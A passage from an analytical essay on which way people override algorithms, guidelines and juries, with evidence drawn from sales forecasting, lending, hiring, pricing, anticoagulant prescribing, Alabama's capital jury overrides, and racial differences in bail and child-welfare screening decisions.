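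The manufacturers' increases were also typically larger than their cuts, which adds to the upward lean. The median increase was 20% and the median cut was 14%. After these changes, the median raised forecast was about 9% too high, while the median lowered forecast was about 2% too low.

Fildes and Goodwin (2007) give a plainer account of the same research in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*. They claim that if the manufacturers had let planners lower forecasts but never raise them, the planners' changes would have improved the average error by over 20 percentage points, instead of 3.6. The 20 points seem to apply only to the forecasts that planners lowered. Averaged over all the forecasts they changed, as the 3.6 points are, the gain would have been about 9 points. That is still a large improvement, but planners who could not raise forecasts could not allow for upcoming promotions,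 and the company would soon run short of stock.

The pattern extended beyond four companies in the early 2000s. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies using a common framework. Raising forecasts was again more likely to make them worse, while lowering them typically helped, particularly when the cut was large. Planners' changes improved forecasts for just over half of the products. The researchers found little evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked, which is the usual reason for letting them change forecasts.

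### Optimism or targets

Optimism may explain the upward lean. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners expect too much of a promotion or a price cut, partly because they absorb the enthusiasm of colleagues in sales and marketing. Bad timing is an unlikely explanation. If planners had been right about a promotion but wrong about the month, most of the changes they made in the month after a wrong-direction change should have been in the right direction. At the manufacturers, 43% of the increases that followed such a change were also in the wrong direction.

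Optimism explains the lowered forecasts less well. Optimistic planners should cut forecasts too little, and Fildes and colleagues (2006) report that the planners did. But at the manufacturers, only about 46% of the lowered forecasts were still above demand, and most of the rest were below it. The paper gives 54% for the retailer, which would fit optimism, but its breakdown of the same forecasts implies about 46% there too. A better explanation may be that planners demand stronger evidence to cut a forecast than to raise one. Federal probation officers' rare downward overrides also seemed more accurate than their upward ones, possibly for the same reason.

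The rival explanation is that targets influence the forecasts. This is clearest at the retailer, where planners often weren't estimating the most likely demand. If the software predicted 500 units, they might enter 550 because that much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand. That number is too high as a forecast, but it may be a sensible amount to stock if an empty shelf costs more than a few unsold units. In such cases, the accuracy figures measure the planners against a standard they were not trying to meet. Fildes and Goodwin still criticise them, because they had never worked out what risk of running out they were willing to accept, and other managers could mistake their figures for estimates of demand.

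Experiments suggest that targets also affect people who are trying only to predict demand. A service-level target is the probability a company sets for getting through a period without running out of stock. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) describes earlier experiments in which forecasters allowed for this target even though the researchers had told them to predict the most likely demand and rewarded them for accuracy. The paper's own experiment had 313 participants, more than 85% of them experienced forecasters, and compared a target of 98.5% with one of 85%. Participants were more likely to forecast too high when a promotion coincided with a high target.

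Whether the product was perishable made no clear difference. Someone deliberately weighing the cost of leftovers against the cost of shortages should forecast lower for food that will spoil. The participants may therefore have raised their estimates because of the target, without thinking much about costs.

Targets can also push forecasts down. A sales manager whose forecast will become her own sales target has a reason to forecast low and then beat it, as the textbook chapter *Beware of limitations* points out. Surveys of forecasters are mixed too. In a 1994 American survey cited by Fildes and colleagues, 70% preferred to forecast too low, while in a later survey cited by Fahimnia and colleagues, 64% thought forecasting too low was the costlier mistake. Upward pressure is very strong inside some companies. Supply Chain Management Review's *The cultural roots of forecasting failures* describes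 firms that use a second, internal forecast as a "business commitment", and says that such forecasts have exceeded demand more than 90% of the time.

So targets can explain a lean in either direction, whereas optimism predicts only an upward one. Targets seem to explain most of the retailer's lean. Both targets and optimism may affect the manufacturers' forecasts, since the planners all said that accuracy was a goal but one company also preferred to forecast high. Changing how forecasters are rewarded would help to separate the two effects. According to the University of Cologne, Lisa Scheele and Ulrich Thonemann tried this in a pilot project at a global drug company and found that rewarding salespeople for accuracy can make their forecasts more accurate. This suggests that incentives matter, although the reward may also have made optimists more careful.

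Unlike bail judges, the planners could check every change they made, because they saw actual demand each week or month whatever they had forecast. They made little use of this opportunity. The software gave them no reliable summary of whether their changes had helped, and none of the companies reviewed why changes had gone in the wrong direction.

### Loans

A lender makes a low-side override when it approves an applicant who scored below the cut-off of its scoring model, which is lenient to the applicant. It makes a high-side override when it refuses an applicant who scored above the cut-off, which is harsh.

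A lender learns much more from overrides that approve a loan than from overrides that refuse one. Suppose 300 of 1,000 applicants score below the cut-off and 700 above it. Loan officers approve 30 of the 300 and refuse 70 of the 700, so the override rate is 10% on both sides. After a year the lender knows how many of the 30 have defaulted. It does not know how many of the 70 would have repaid, because it never lent them the money, so a manager can hardly ever show that a refusal was a mistake.

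Many loan officers have reasons to want loans approved. If they cared only about avoiding visible mistakes, they would make mostly high-side overrides, much as probation officers raise risk levels. A presentation of the experiment *Rise of the Machines* cites earlier research in which loan officers had incentives to manipulate the facts they entered about applicants to get loans approved. Such manipulation would be a hidden, lenient override, by the same method that pretrial officers in Virginia used when they re-entered a defendant's employment history.

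The experiment took place at one of the ten largest car lenders and compared an algorithm with human underwriting, the process of deciding whether to lend and on what terms. The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that the algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% fewer defaults. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the humans did much worse on risky and complex ones. The gap was wider at thresholds where the underwriter's interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's. This suggests that the underwriters' incentives distorted some of their decisions, but it is only indirect evidence about overrides because they were not overriding the algorithm.

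In a direct test of discretion, lenders improved on a credit-scoring model. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, worked with a company that supplies credit scores to a large group of lenders. They gave a randomly chosen half of the lenders a slider on the company's platform for adjusting the machine's score. Lenders with the slider departed from the model's recommended credit line, and larger falls in late payment and bigger sales orders followed (discussed in Sutherland, 2021, *Technology is changing lending*).

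Those two improvements would normally conflict, because cutting a customer's credit makes late payment less likely but also limits what the customer can order, and extending more credit does the reverse. The easiest explanation for getting both is that the lenders moved credit from worse customers to better ones, which would require overrides in both directions. That is only an inference, since a lender that cut credit for the worst customers might also have attracted larger orders from the rest by other means.

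*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) supports the idea that loan officers can help under the right conditions. It examines a company that lends to small businesses in Zhejiang, China. According to the study's slides, people alone made the company's loan decisions from 2016 to 2020, and AI alone made them from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, loan officers have made the decisions based on an AI recommendation. The officers added more to profits when a decision drew on soft information, meaning impressions and local knowledge that do not fit on a form, and less when their interests diverged from the company's.

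The other study was a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University. Loan officers encouraged to question the AI's recommendations made more accurate and fairer decisions than those who accepted them automatically, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). Disagreeing with the AI sometimes benefited both lender and borrower. Some of the useful overrides may therefore have been lenient, although a borrower can also benefit from being refused a loan that he could not repay.

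None of this shows whether overrides in lending usually go towards approval or refusal. Fear of defaults gives loan officers a reason to refuse, while rewards for making loans encourage them to approve, and the balance could easily differ between two branches of the same bank.

### Hiring

In hiring, an override usually helps one applicant and hurts another. Suppose a manager has one vacancy and two applicants, and hires the one with the lower test score. Her override is lenient towards the person she hires and harsh towards the person she passes over. If the number of jobs is fixed, there will always be as many harsh overrides as lenient ones. Researchers can still test whether managers favour particular kinds of applicant, or whether their choices turn out well.

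Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied the second of these questions at 15 firms that employed low-skilled service workers. The firms introduced an online job test gradually across their locations. According to *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, managers learned whether each applicant was in the highest-scoring, middle or lowest group. The firms encouraged managers to use the result but left the choice to them.

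Introducing the test increased how long new workers stayed, the main measure of success, by about 15%. Among managers with similar applicant pools, workers left sooner when hired by those who appeared to overrule the test more often. If these managers had been spotting talent that the test missed, their workers should have stayed longer. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because of bias or error.

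Because the study compares managers, it does not show that any particular exception was a mistake. A manager may hire a low scorer because the high scorers have already taken jobs elsewhere, which only looks like an override. Comparing similar applicant pools does not entirely remove this problem. Firms also want more than long tenure, and a manager might reasonably prefer someone who works fast for six months to someone who works slowly for a year. The firm that sold the test also supplied the data. Even so, the result fits what Grove and Meehl suspected about overrides of formulas in general.

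### Prices and products

Shops are a good place to test overrides because managers make decisions about thousands of products and researchers can experiment on some of them. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) tested how profits changed at a car parts retailer when merchants could overrule a tool that used data to decide which products to drop. A merchant who keeps a part that the tool would drop may know about local demand that isn't in the sales records yet, or may just be reluctant to give up a familiar product.

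Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two experiments at Zalando, a large European online shop where algorithms set most prices and managers can override them. Together the experiments covered more than 700,000 products, according to a summary of *Human Machine Interaction in Pricing*. The first used a forecast of profit margins to identify products on which managers' interventions would probably do badly, and blocked interventions on those products.

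Blocking the overrides that look worst is a practical policy for a shop but a poor way to judge managers in general. A rise in profits would show that the forecast could identify bad overrides, and the rest might still be good. Pricing does make it easier to measure the direction of overrides, because a manager can move nearly any price up or down, which keeps the ceiling effect small. The labels "harsh" and "lenient" are less useful for pricing, because a price cut that pleases customers may reduce the shop's margin.

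### Drugs to prevent strokes

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that makes strokes more likely. Anticoagulants, drugs that stop blood from clotting, reduce the risk of a stroke but increase the risk of serious bleeding. Guidelines recommend treatment for patients whose stroke risk is high enough to outweigh the risk of bleeding.

Doctors can override a guideline only if they know about it, so Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2020), in *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, used software to search doctors' notes for when each doctor first mentioned the guidelines. After that point doctors followed them more closely, but still far from perfectly. The researchers then used data from eight randomised trials to estimate how much different kinds of patient gain from the stroke-prevention drugs that the guidelines cover. Most departures from the guidelines did not match any measurable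 difference in benefit. The researchers estimate that stricter adherence could prevent 24% more strokes than the drugs already do.

The additional strokes prevented must come from treating patients whom doctors had left untreated despite the guidelines, because taking the drug away from someone at low risk prevents no strokes. Other evidence suggests that such omissions are common. *Electronic physician notifications to improve guideline-based anticoagulation in atrial fibrillation* (Ashburner, Atlas and colleagues, 2018) starts from the observation that many patients at elevated risk get no anticoagulant. The cardiology magazine DAIC (2016) reports a study in which 48% of the patients at the highest risk had no prescription.

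The 48% is limited evidence of direction, because the guidelines recommend treatment for everyone in that group and departures could only be away from treatment. Establishing the overall direction would also require counting the low-risk patients who received the drug without needing it. Departures still seem likely to be mostly away from treatment, given how many high-risk patients do not receive it.

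Some of these doctors may have been right. The study's senior author says in DAIC that cardiologists lack good data on patients who also have coronary artery disease and already take other anti-clotting drugs. *Are Guidelines Worth Following?*, a more recent set of slides by Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2025), notes that trials usually exclude higher-risk patients and that guidelines often do not cover complicated cases. Such cases are common, since half of patients in Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, take five or more medications. If the trials left out the frailest patients, the finding of "no measurable difference in benefit" does not cover them, and a doctor who fears a fatal bleed in a frail patient may know something about that patient that the trials could not capture.

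The two kinds of error also look different to the doctor. If a patient on an anticoagulant bleeds, the prescription is an obvious possible cause, whereas people may blame an untreated patient's stroke on the disease. Concern about liability could strengthen a preference for risking the stroke rather than the bleed.

Prescribing software has no alert for a missing drug, so records of dismissed alerts would give a misleading picture of which way doctors override. For example, a doctor might have 100 patients for whom the guidelines recommend an anticoagulant, and prescribe it to 55 of them. If her software warns her about bleeding for 20 of the 55 and she dismisses every warning, the alert log will contain 20 overrides, all towards treatment. Comparing her prescriptions with the guidelines would instead show 45 overrides away from treatment, one for each patient who did not get the drug.

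### The settings compared

The direction of overrides does not depend only on which errors people can see. Defaults are the visible error in lending, but loan officers may still lean towards approval if they gain from approving loans. The next table includes federal probation for comparison. The "Usual direction" entries are based on large counts for probation and forecasting, and on less direct evidence for medicine.

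| Setting | Usual direction of overrides | Most visible error | Who bears its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal probation | Towards a higher risk level | A new crime by someone at a low level | The victim |
| Manufacturers' sales forecasts | Slightly upward | Unsold stock, or orders that the company cannot fill | The company and its customers |
| The retailer's sales forecasts | Upward | An empty shelf | The retailer and its customers |
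| Lending | None established; incentives pull both ways | A default on an approved loan | The lender |
| Hiring for a fixed number of jobs | None, because one applicant's gain is another's loss | A new worker who soon leaves | The employer |
| Online prices | None established | A product that sells badly or at a loss | The shop |
| Anticoagulants | Probably away from treatment | Bleeding in a treated patient | The patient |

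## Overrides of jury verdicts and other collective decisions

The usual reason for letting planners, lenders and doctors override software or written guidelines is that they may have information that the software or guidelines leave out. That reason is weaker when one person overrides a group that heard the same evidence. Until 2017, trial judges in Alabama could override a jury's choice between death and life imprisonment without parole.

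The web page for the Equal Justice Initiative's *The Death Penalty in Alabama* (2011) gives 112 overrides since 1976. In 91% of them, the judge imposed death after the jury had chosen life. The report itself lists 107 overrides up to July 2011, 98 to death and 9 to life, with the judge and year for each. The initiative is a legal advocacy organisation that opposed the practice, but its count seems sound. Its list has 30 overrides to death in the 1980s and 44 in the 1990s. Justice Sotomayor gives the same numbers in her dissent in *Woodward v. Alabama* (2013), citing a list by the sociologist Michael Radelet, though the two lists may share sources.

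### The law in Alabama

After convicting someone of capital murder, the jury sat for a second hearing on the sentence. Prosecutors had to prove at least one aggravating circumstance, such as killing for money, and the defence could offer mitigating ones, such as an abusive childhood. A death verdict needed ten of the twelve votes and a life verdict needed seven. The judge then weighed the same factors again, sometimes with evidence the jurors never heard. The statute required judges to "consider" the jury's verdict but did not specify how much weight to give it.

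Louise Harris challenged that omission. A jury had convicted her of arranging her husband's murder for his death benefits. Witnesses said she went to church, worked three jobs and was raising seven children, and the jurors voted 7–5 for life in prison. The judge decided that the financial motive far outweighed everything in her favour and sentenced her to death.

In *Harris v. Alabama* (1995), the US Supreme Court ruled against Harris by eight votes to one. The majority reasoned that because the Constitution, as then interpreted, allowed a judge to impose a death sentence without any jury, a state could also ask judges to consider a jury's view and trust them to weigh it properly.

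Justice Stevens dissented, noting that Alabama judges had by then overridden 47 life verdicts and only 5 death verdicts. The majority thought these figures inconclusive, because nobody knew how often a jury's advice had led a judge to choose life instead of death. Stevens replied that most states with the death penalty left the decision to the jury, so the right comparison was a system in which the judge had no say. Only Stevens's comparison measures the direction of overrides, because it compares each sentence with the one the jury had chosen.

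The override ended because, as the Death Penalty Information Center explains, the Supreme Court held in *Hurst v. Florida* (2016) that the jury alone must find the facts needed for a death sentence. Florida gave up its override that year, and the Delaware Supreme Court held that Delaware's law violated the jury's constitutional role. Alabama abolished its override in April 2017, but its prosecutors argue that the change does not affect people whom judges had already sentenced.

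### How many verdicts there were to override

Judges could have overridden life and death verdicts at the same rate and still produced 98 overrides to death and 9 to life, if juries had returned eleven life verdicts for every death verdict.

The Equal Justice Initiative does not report how many life verdicts judges accepted, but its figures allow an estimate of how often they overrode death verdicts. Houston County's 27 death sentences were 6% of the state's total since 1977, so the total was about 450. Subtracting the 98 death sentences that judges imposed over life verdicts and adding the 9 death verdicts they rejected gives about 360 death verdicts, of which judges overrode about 2.5%. For the same rate to apply to life verdicts, juries would have had to return almost 4,000 of them, which is hardly credible in a state with about 13 death sentences a year. Judges therefore overrode life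 verdicts at a higher rate than death verdicts, although the size of the difference is uncertain. They overrode about a quarter of life verdicts if there were 400, and about a tenth if there were 1,000.

The voting rule may explain part of the lean. Every death verdict had at least ten supporters, but a life verdict could pass 7–5, as in Harris's case. Even a judge with no preference for either sentence would probably disagree more often with a verdict that nearly half the jury opposed. The voting rule cannot explain all the overrides, because at least 33 of the 98 went against nine or more jurors.

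The initiative also notes that judges overrode 14 unanimous life verdicts but only 7 that were 11–1, and argues that a rational system would show the opposite. These counts again leave out how many verdicts of each kind there were. Jurors try to reach agreement, so unanimous verdicts may have been far more common than 11–1 verdicts, and judges may have overridden a smaller share of the unanimous ones.

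Judges sometimes had information the jury lacked. In Woodward's case, the jury voted 8–4 for life. The judge then heard further evidence about the defendant's childhood and family, which left him "underwhelmed", and imposed a death sentence. Judges can also compare the many murder cases they see, whereas most jurors see only one. *Rejecting the Jury* (Radelet, 1985) examined 326 death sentences in Florida, which had a similar system. It found no significant difference between the 84 cases in which the jury had recommended life and the rest on 11 characteristics, including the race and age of the victim.

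A defender of overrides could argue from this that judges were correcting juries that had been unusually lenient about ordinary capital murders. But the jurors may have had reasons that the 11 characteristics do not capture, such as lingering doubt about guilt.

### The election evidence

Alabama's trial judges face partisan elections every six years, and the Equal Justice Initiative blames those elections for the overrides that imposed death sentences. In its best-known comparison, overrides made up 30% of new death sentences in 2008, an election year, and 7% in 1997, a non-election year.

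According to the report's own list, those percentages are based on three overrides in 2008 and one in 1997. If one of the three judges in 2008 had accepted the jury's verdict, that year's figure would have been about 22%. The evidence from other years is mixed. Equal Justice Initiative's *More than 80 People Sentenced to Death in Alabama* (2008) also gives 30% for 2006, an election year. But overrides made up half of all death sentences in both 1990 and 1991, and 1991 was not an election year.

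A fairer comparison uses every year. Of the 98 overrides to death, 55 came in even-numbered years, when Alabama holds its elections, and 43 in odd-numbered years. Excluding 2011, which the list covers only in part, the average is 3.7 overrides a year in election years and 3.0 in other years. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about a third of the time. This test is crude because each judge is up for election in only one of every three election years, so the average could hide a real effect. A proper test would match each override to that judge's next election and count the life verdicts the judge let stand.

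The one statistical analysis Sotomayor cites is not independent. Bryan Stevenson, the initiative's director, told a symposium that a "mini-multiple regression analysis" had found a significant correlation between overrides and election years in most of the counties with overrides. Even by 2011, only three counties had more than six overrides to death, so there was very little data for a county-by-county test.

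The Alabama Criminal Defense Lawyers Association makes a much stronger claim, cited in The Week's *Study*, that 80% of 111 overrides came in the year before the judge's re-election. That would be a very large effect, since a year is only a sixth of a judge's term. But only 56% of the overrides in the initiative's list came in even-numbered years, so the claim could be right only if many of the odd-year overrides came late in the year before an election. The list gives no months, so it can't be used to check this.

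Some judges had voters in mind. One judge, who had overridden one life verdict, told the *Birmingham News* that voter reaction does "have some impact, especially in high-profile cases". Ferrill McRae of Mobile County, who overrode six life verdicts and no death verdicts, ran television advertisements naming murderers he had sentenced to death, including one whose jury had voted for a life sentence.

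All the judges faced elections, so elections do not explain why some overrode juries much more often than others. Five judges made 22 of the 98 overrides to death, and no other judge made more than two. Mobile County accounted for 10% of the state's death sentences but 16% of its overrides to death. *Localism and Capital Judicial Override in Jefferson County, Alabama* finds parochial and libertarian attitudes in all the sentencing opinions it examined from Jefferson County, and suggests that local culture matters. Jefferson County has the most overrides to death, but it also has the most people, and the same attitudes may be just as common in other counties.

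### Florida and Delaware

Florida, Indiana and Delaware gave more protection to a jury's recommendation of a life sentence. In *Tedder v. State* (1975), Florida's supreme court told judges to give a jury's recommendation "great weight". Judges could override a recommendation of life only if "virtually no reasonable person could differ" about imposing a death sentence. Indiana's supreme court set a similar standard for that state's override in 1989, and Delaware adopted almost the same standard as Florida after introducing its override in 1991.

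| State and period | Overrides to death | Overrides to life |
|---|---|---|
| Alabama, 1976 to mid-2011 | 98 | 9 |
| Florida, 1972 to early 1992 | 134 | About 51 known |
| Florida, mid-1996 to mid-2001 | 4 | 15 |
| Indiana, 1980 to early 1994 | 8 | 4 |
| Delaware, from 1991 | One defendant | Most overrides |

In the first two decades of Florida's override, judges also used it mostly to impose death sentences, although the imbalance was smaller than the known cases suggest. Radelet and Mello (1992), in *Death-to-Life Overrides*, explain that nobody kept a central record of overrides to life. Defendants sentenced to life do not appeal directly to the state supreme court, so its files do not include them. Radelet and Mello found 51 overrides to life through letters, personal contacts and newspaper clippings, and do not claim to have found them all.

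By the late 1990s the direction had reversed, and Florida judges were overriding more jury recommendations of death than of life. For the Florida Senate's *A Survey of the Jury's Role in Sentencing in Death Penalty Cases* (2001), prosecutors reported 131 recommendations of death over five years. Judges overrode 15 of them, or 11%, along with 4 recommendations of life. The survey does not give the total number of life recommendations, but their override rate would have been as high as 11% only if there had been about 35 or fewer. There were probably more, and the rate was probably lower, since prosecutors had sought death in 322 cases. The Senate's staff warn that the data are approximate, and the totals do not quite add up.

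The "great weight" standard alone cannot explain the reversal, because it dated from 1975 and judges still overrode juries to impose death 89 times in the 1980s. But the state supreme court began to enforce the standard more strictly. It upheld 11 of the 15 overrides to death it reviewed in 1984–85, but only 2 of 11 in 1986–87. Overrides to death fell to 26 in the 1990s and stopped after 1999. Witnesses before a state commission thought judges had given up because the court reversed so many. Florida elected its trial judges throughout, though without party labels, so elected judges can become much less harsh when a higher court checks them. Other things also changed in those years, however, and the timing does not prove that the court caused the decline.

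Florida's voting rule may also have contributed, since a bare majority of jurors could recommend death. In the 1990s the state supreme court decided appeals of 400 death sentences that juries had recommended. In 205 of them, fewer than ten jurors had voted for death, too few for a death verdict in Alabama. Florida judges therefore saw many weakly supported recommendations of death while Alabama judges saw none, which alone would produce more overrides to life in Florida.

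Delaware's judges, who are appointed, used the override mainly to impose life sentences. They sentenced only one defendant to death against a jury's recommendation, and the state supreme court threw out that sentence twice. This fits the theory that elections make judges harsher, but Delaware also had a stricter standard for overrides than Alabama, and it had only a few cases.

Delaware's appointed judges were not lenient overall either. In *The Death Penalty*, Hans, Blume and colleagues studied all of the state's capital sentencing hearings from 1977 to 2007, a period that includes the switch from juries to judges. The Death Penalty Information Center's *The Effects of Judge vs Jury Sentencing* (2014) quotes their conclusion that the switch made death sentences more likely. Both findings can be true because a count of overrides omits cases in which a divided jury recommended death and the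 judge agreed.

### One-way powers

Florida nearly had an override that could only help defendants. After the US Supreme Court struck down existing death penalty laws as arbitrary in 1972, Florida's legislators wrote a replacement. The state Senate wanted to let judges override a jury's choice of death but not its choice of life, while the House wanted to exclude juries from sentencing. They compromised by allowing overrides in both directions, partly because they mistakenly thought the Supreme Court's decision required it.

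Radelet and Mello prefer the Senate's version, which resembles the rule for verdicts on guilt, under which a judge may acquit a defendant the jury found guilty but may not convict one the jury acquitted.

The Florida Supreme Court also reviewed overrides in only one direction. By the end of 1991, it had reversed 101 of the 136 overrides it had decided on direct appeal. Judges' decisions to impose life sentences never reached it on direct appeal, so its record cannot show whether it would have been equally strict with them.

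Some one-way powers can only make outcomes harsher. If a governor can block a parole board's releases but cannot free anyone the board has refused, every override keeps someone in prison, so the informative figure is the share of releases that the governor blocks. Research funding is more like hiring, because a funder with a fixed number of equal grants can depart from its peer reviewers' ranking only by taking a grant from one applicant and giving it to another.

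## Whether the direction depends on who is being judged

Most of the counts so far combine everyone a decision-maker judged. Combined counts can hide differences in direction between groups, because judges who are harsh towards one group and lenient towards another may produce an even split overall. Separate counts for each group can also mislead, because a tool may recommend detention for one group far more often than for another.

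The best-known field studies conflict less than they appear to, because overrides can narrow a gap between two groups without favouring either group. Kentucky judges rejected lenient bail recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants at the same risk level. In a Pennsylvania child-welfare office, workers' overrides left a smaller gap between Black and white children than the tool alone would have.

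### Two courts with the same counts

Suppose two courts each judge 500 defendants from group A and 500 from group B. The percentages show the override rate by recommendation.

| Court and group | Release recommended | Detention recommended | Harsh overrides | Lenient overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First court, A | 250 | 250 | 40 (16%) | 10 (4%) |
| First court, B | 250 | 250 | 10 (4%) | 40 (16%) |
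| Second court, A | 400 | 100 | 40 (10%) | 10 (10%) |
| Second court, B | 100 | 400 | 10 (10%) | 40 (10%) |

Both courts have 50 harsh overrides and 50 lenient ones, and group A gets most of the harsh ones in both. Judges in the first court treat the groups differently, but judges in the second override one in ten recommendations regardless of what the tool recommends or who is being judged, so the difference between the groups there comes entirely from the tool's recommendations.

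The second court's overrides also narrow the gap between the groups. The tool would have detained 100 people from group A and 400 from group B, and the judges detain 130 and 370. With $h$ and $l$ again as the override rates on release and detention recommendations, and $d$ as the share of a group whom the tool would detain, the share detained after overrides is

$$d(1-l) + (1-d)h = h + d(1-h-l)$$

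If $h$ and $l$ are the same for both groups, the new gap is the old one multiplied by $1-h-l$. That factor can't exceed 1, so applying the same override rates to both groups never widens the gap and usually shrinks it. If the gap widens, the override rates must therefore differ between the groups, but the gap can narrow even when they are the same.

### Experiments on race and advice

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, tested whether people use the same risk tool differently for Black and white defendants. The 554 participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, not judges. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated, in steps of 10 percentage points, each defendant's chance of missing court or being arrested if released before trial. Some participants, chosen at random, also saw the tool's estimates. Participants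 earned more money for more accurate answers.

The profiles gave race and gender as well as the five facts that the tool used, which covered age, offence and criminal record. Participants therefore had almost no information that the tool lacked. The tool gave only a prediction, so participants who departed from it were not strictly overriding it.

Green and Chen measured the tool's influence as $(t-c)/(r-c)$, where $c$ is people's average estimate without the tool, $t$ is their average with it, and $r$ is the tool's own estimate. A value of 0 means that people ignored the tool, and 1 means that they adopted its estimate. When the tool's estimate was lower than people's own, its influence was about 0.6 for both races. When the tool's estimate was higher, its influence was 25.9% stronger for Black defendants (0.68) than for white defendants (0.54).

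The difference is modest in practice. If people would have guessed 30% and the tool gave 50%, their final estimate, calculated from these figures, would be about 44% for a Black defendant and 41% for a white one. Among defendants whom the tool rated higher than people did, seeing the tool's estimate raised people's average estimate by 7.5 points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants.

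Participants leaned towards lower risk than the tool estimated only when the defendant was white. For white defendants, they went above its estimate 22.0% of the time and below it 37.2% of the time. For Black defendants, the figures were 30.0% and 29.2%. Participants were therefore 36.4% more likely to go above the tool for a Black defendant than for a white one. This difference is not visible in the overall figures, which were 26.9% above and 32.3% below.

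Race itself may not have caused this second difference. Once Green and Chen accounted for the other facts in each profile, race had no significant association with departures from the tool's estimates. Participants tended to give higher estimates than the tool for younger defendants, violent charges and longer records, and the Black defendants had longer records on average. The tool's estimates already included those facts, so participants counted them twice, much as federal probation officers did. But race was independently associated with how much participants raised their own estimates when the tool's was higher, so double-counting doesn't explain everything.

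Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) use the term "selective adherence" for following advice when it fits a stereotype. In their experiments, participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. The first experiment found no automation bias. The second varied the teacher's ethnic background, and participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference, so selective adherence may not be specific to algorithms.

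In their third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no selective adherence. They suggest that the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results, had made officials more alert to bias. This explanation is plausible, but they had no comparable group of civil servants from before the scandal. Officials may always have behaved differently from the citizens in the earlier experiments, or the second experiment's result may have been due to chance.

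In *‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment with a mock predictive policing system, Dutch police officers followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations did not increase their trust. This tendency would produce selective adherence if an officer's intuition includes a stereotype, but it would also let an officer with sound intuition reject bad advice.

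### Kentucky's lenient default

Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, examined 383,080 initial bail decisions that Kentucky judges made about male defendants, from two years before the state's 2011 reform to two years after. The reform made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants, and judges had to give a reason for departing from it.

The racial gap in release without money bail widened after the reform. Black defendants had higher risk levels on average, but this did not explain the gap, because judges overrode the default more often for Black defendants than for white defendants at the same risk level. In Albright's later study, 91.5% of Black defendants and 94.8% of white defendants would have received lenient bail if judges had followed the recommendations, but judges gave it to 36.7% and 46%.

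Albright considered three explanations: the defendants differed in ways the judges could see, some judges responded to the reform more than others, or the same judge treated similar defendants differently. Accounting for charges, criminal history and other recorded facts made little difference. For low-risk defendants, differences between judges explained most of the change. Judges in counties with larger Black populations responded less to the new default.

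Differences between judges can produce a racial gap in overrides even if no judge treats the races differently. Suppose two judges each see 1,000 defendants with lenient recommendations, and each overrides at the same rate regardless of race. The first overrides 70% of the recommendations, and half of the defendants are Black. The second overrides 40%, and a tenth are Black. If the rest are white, the combined override rate is 65% for Black defendants and 51% for white ones. Telling each judge to treat the races consistently would not reduce this gap, because both already do.

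For moderate-risk defendants, the gap remained when Albright compared decisions by the same judge in the same month. This is better evidence that race affected how judges used the default, though Albright calls it suggestive. Race may have mattered because judges saw only a risk level, and "moderate" covered every score from 6 to 13. A judge who didn't know the score might guess that a Black defendant's was near the top of that range. Albright cites theoretical work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan showing that simplified predictions can give decision-makers a reason to consider group membership.

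### Child-welfare screening in Pennsylvania

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of possible child neglect to investigate. Since 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has shown them a score from 1 to 20. The first version of the score reflected the predicted chance that someone would report the child again or that the county would place the child in foster care. An investigation counts here as the harsh outcome because it intrudes on the family, although a child in danger may need one.

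*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the workers' decisions with what the tool would have done alone, assuming that it would investigate every child with a score of 15 or more and nobody else. The county then supplied better data, and *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison.

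| Share investigated | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone, original data | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20 |
| Workers, original data | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |
| Tool alone, corrected data | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers, corrected data | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The workers' decisions more than halved the gap in both the original and the corrected data. The net effect of their overrides was lenient for Black children in both versions. For white children, it was slightly harsh in the original data and lenient in the corrected data, though less lenient than for Black children.

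The corrected totals could have arisen even if workers treated the groups the same. Workers who overrode 37% of the recommendations to investigate and 23% of the recommendations not to, regardless of race, would have produced the same four percentages. The gap would have shrunk because the tool recommended investigating Black children more often, as in the second invented court.

In Cheng and colleagues' original data, workers rejected about 31% of the tool's recommendations to investigate Black children and 35% of those to investigate white children. Among children the tool recommended not investigating, workers investigated about 45% of Black children and 40% of white children. (The 40% is derived from the paper's totals, which conflict with a percentage in its text.) So for the same recommendation, workers were slightly harsher towards Black families, even though their overrides narrowed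 the gap.

This isn't good evidence of prejudice either. Among children with a high score, 52% of Black children and 44% of white children were in the top band, where the county required an investigation unless a supervisor overrode the requirement. Workers who paid attention to the score and ignored race would also have investigated a larger share of the high-scoring Black children than of the high-scoring white children.

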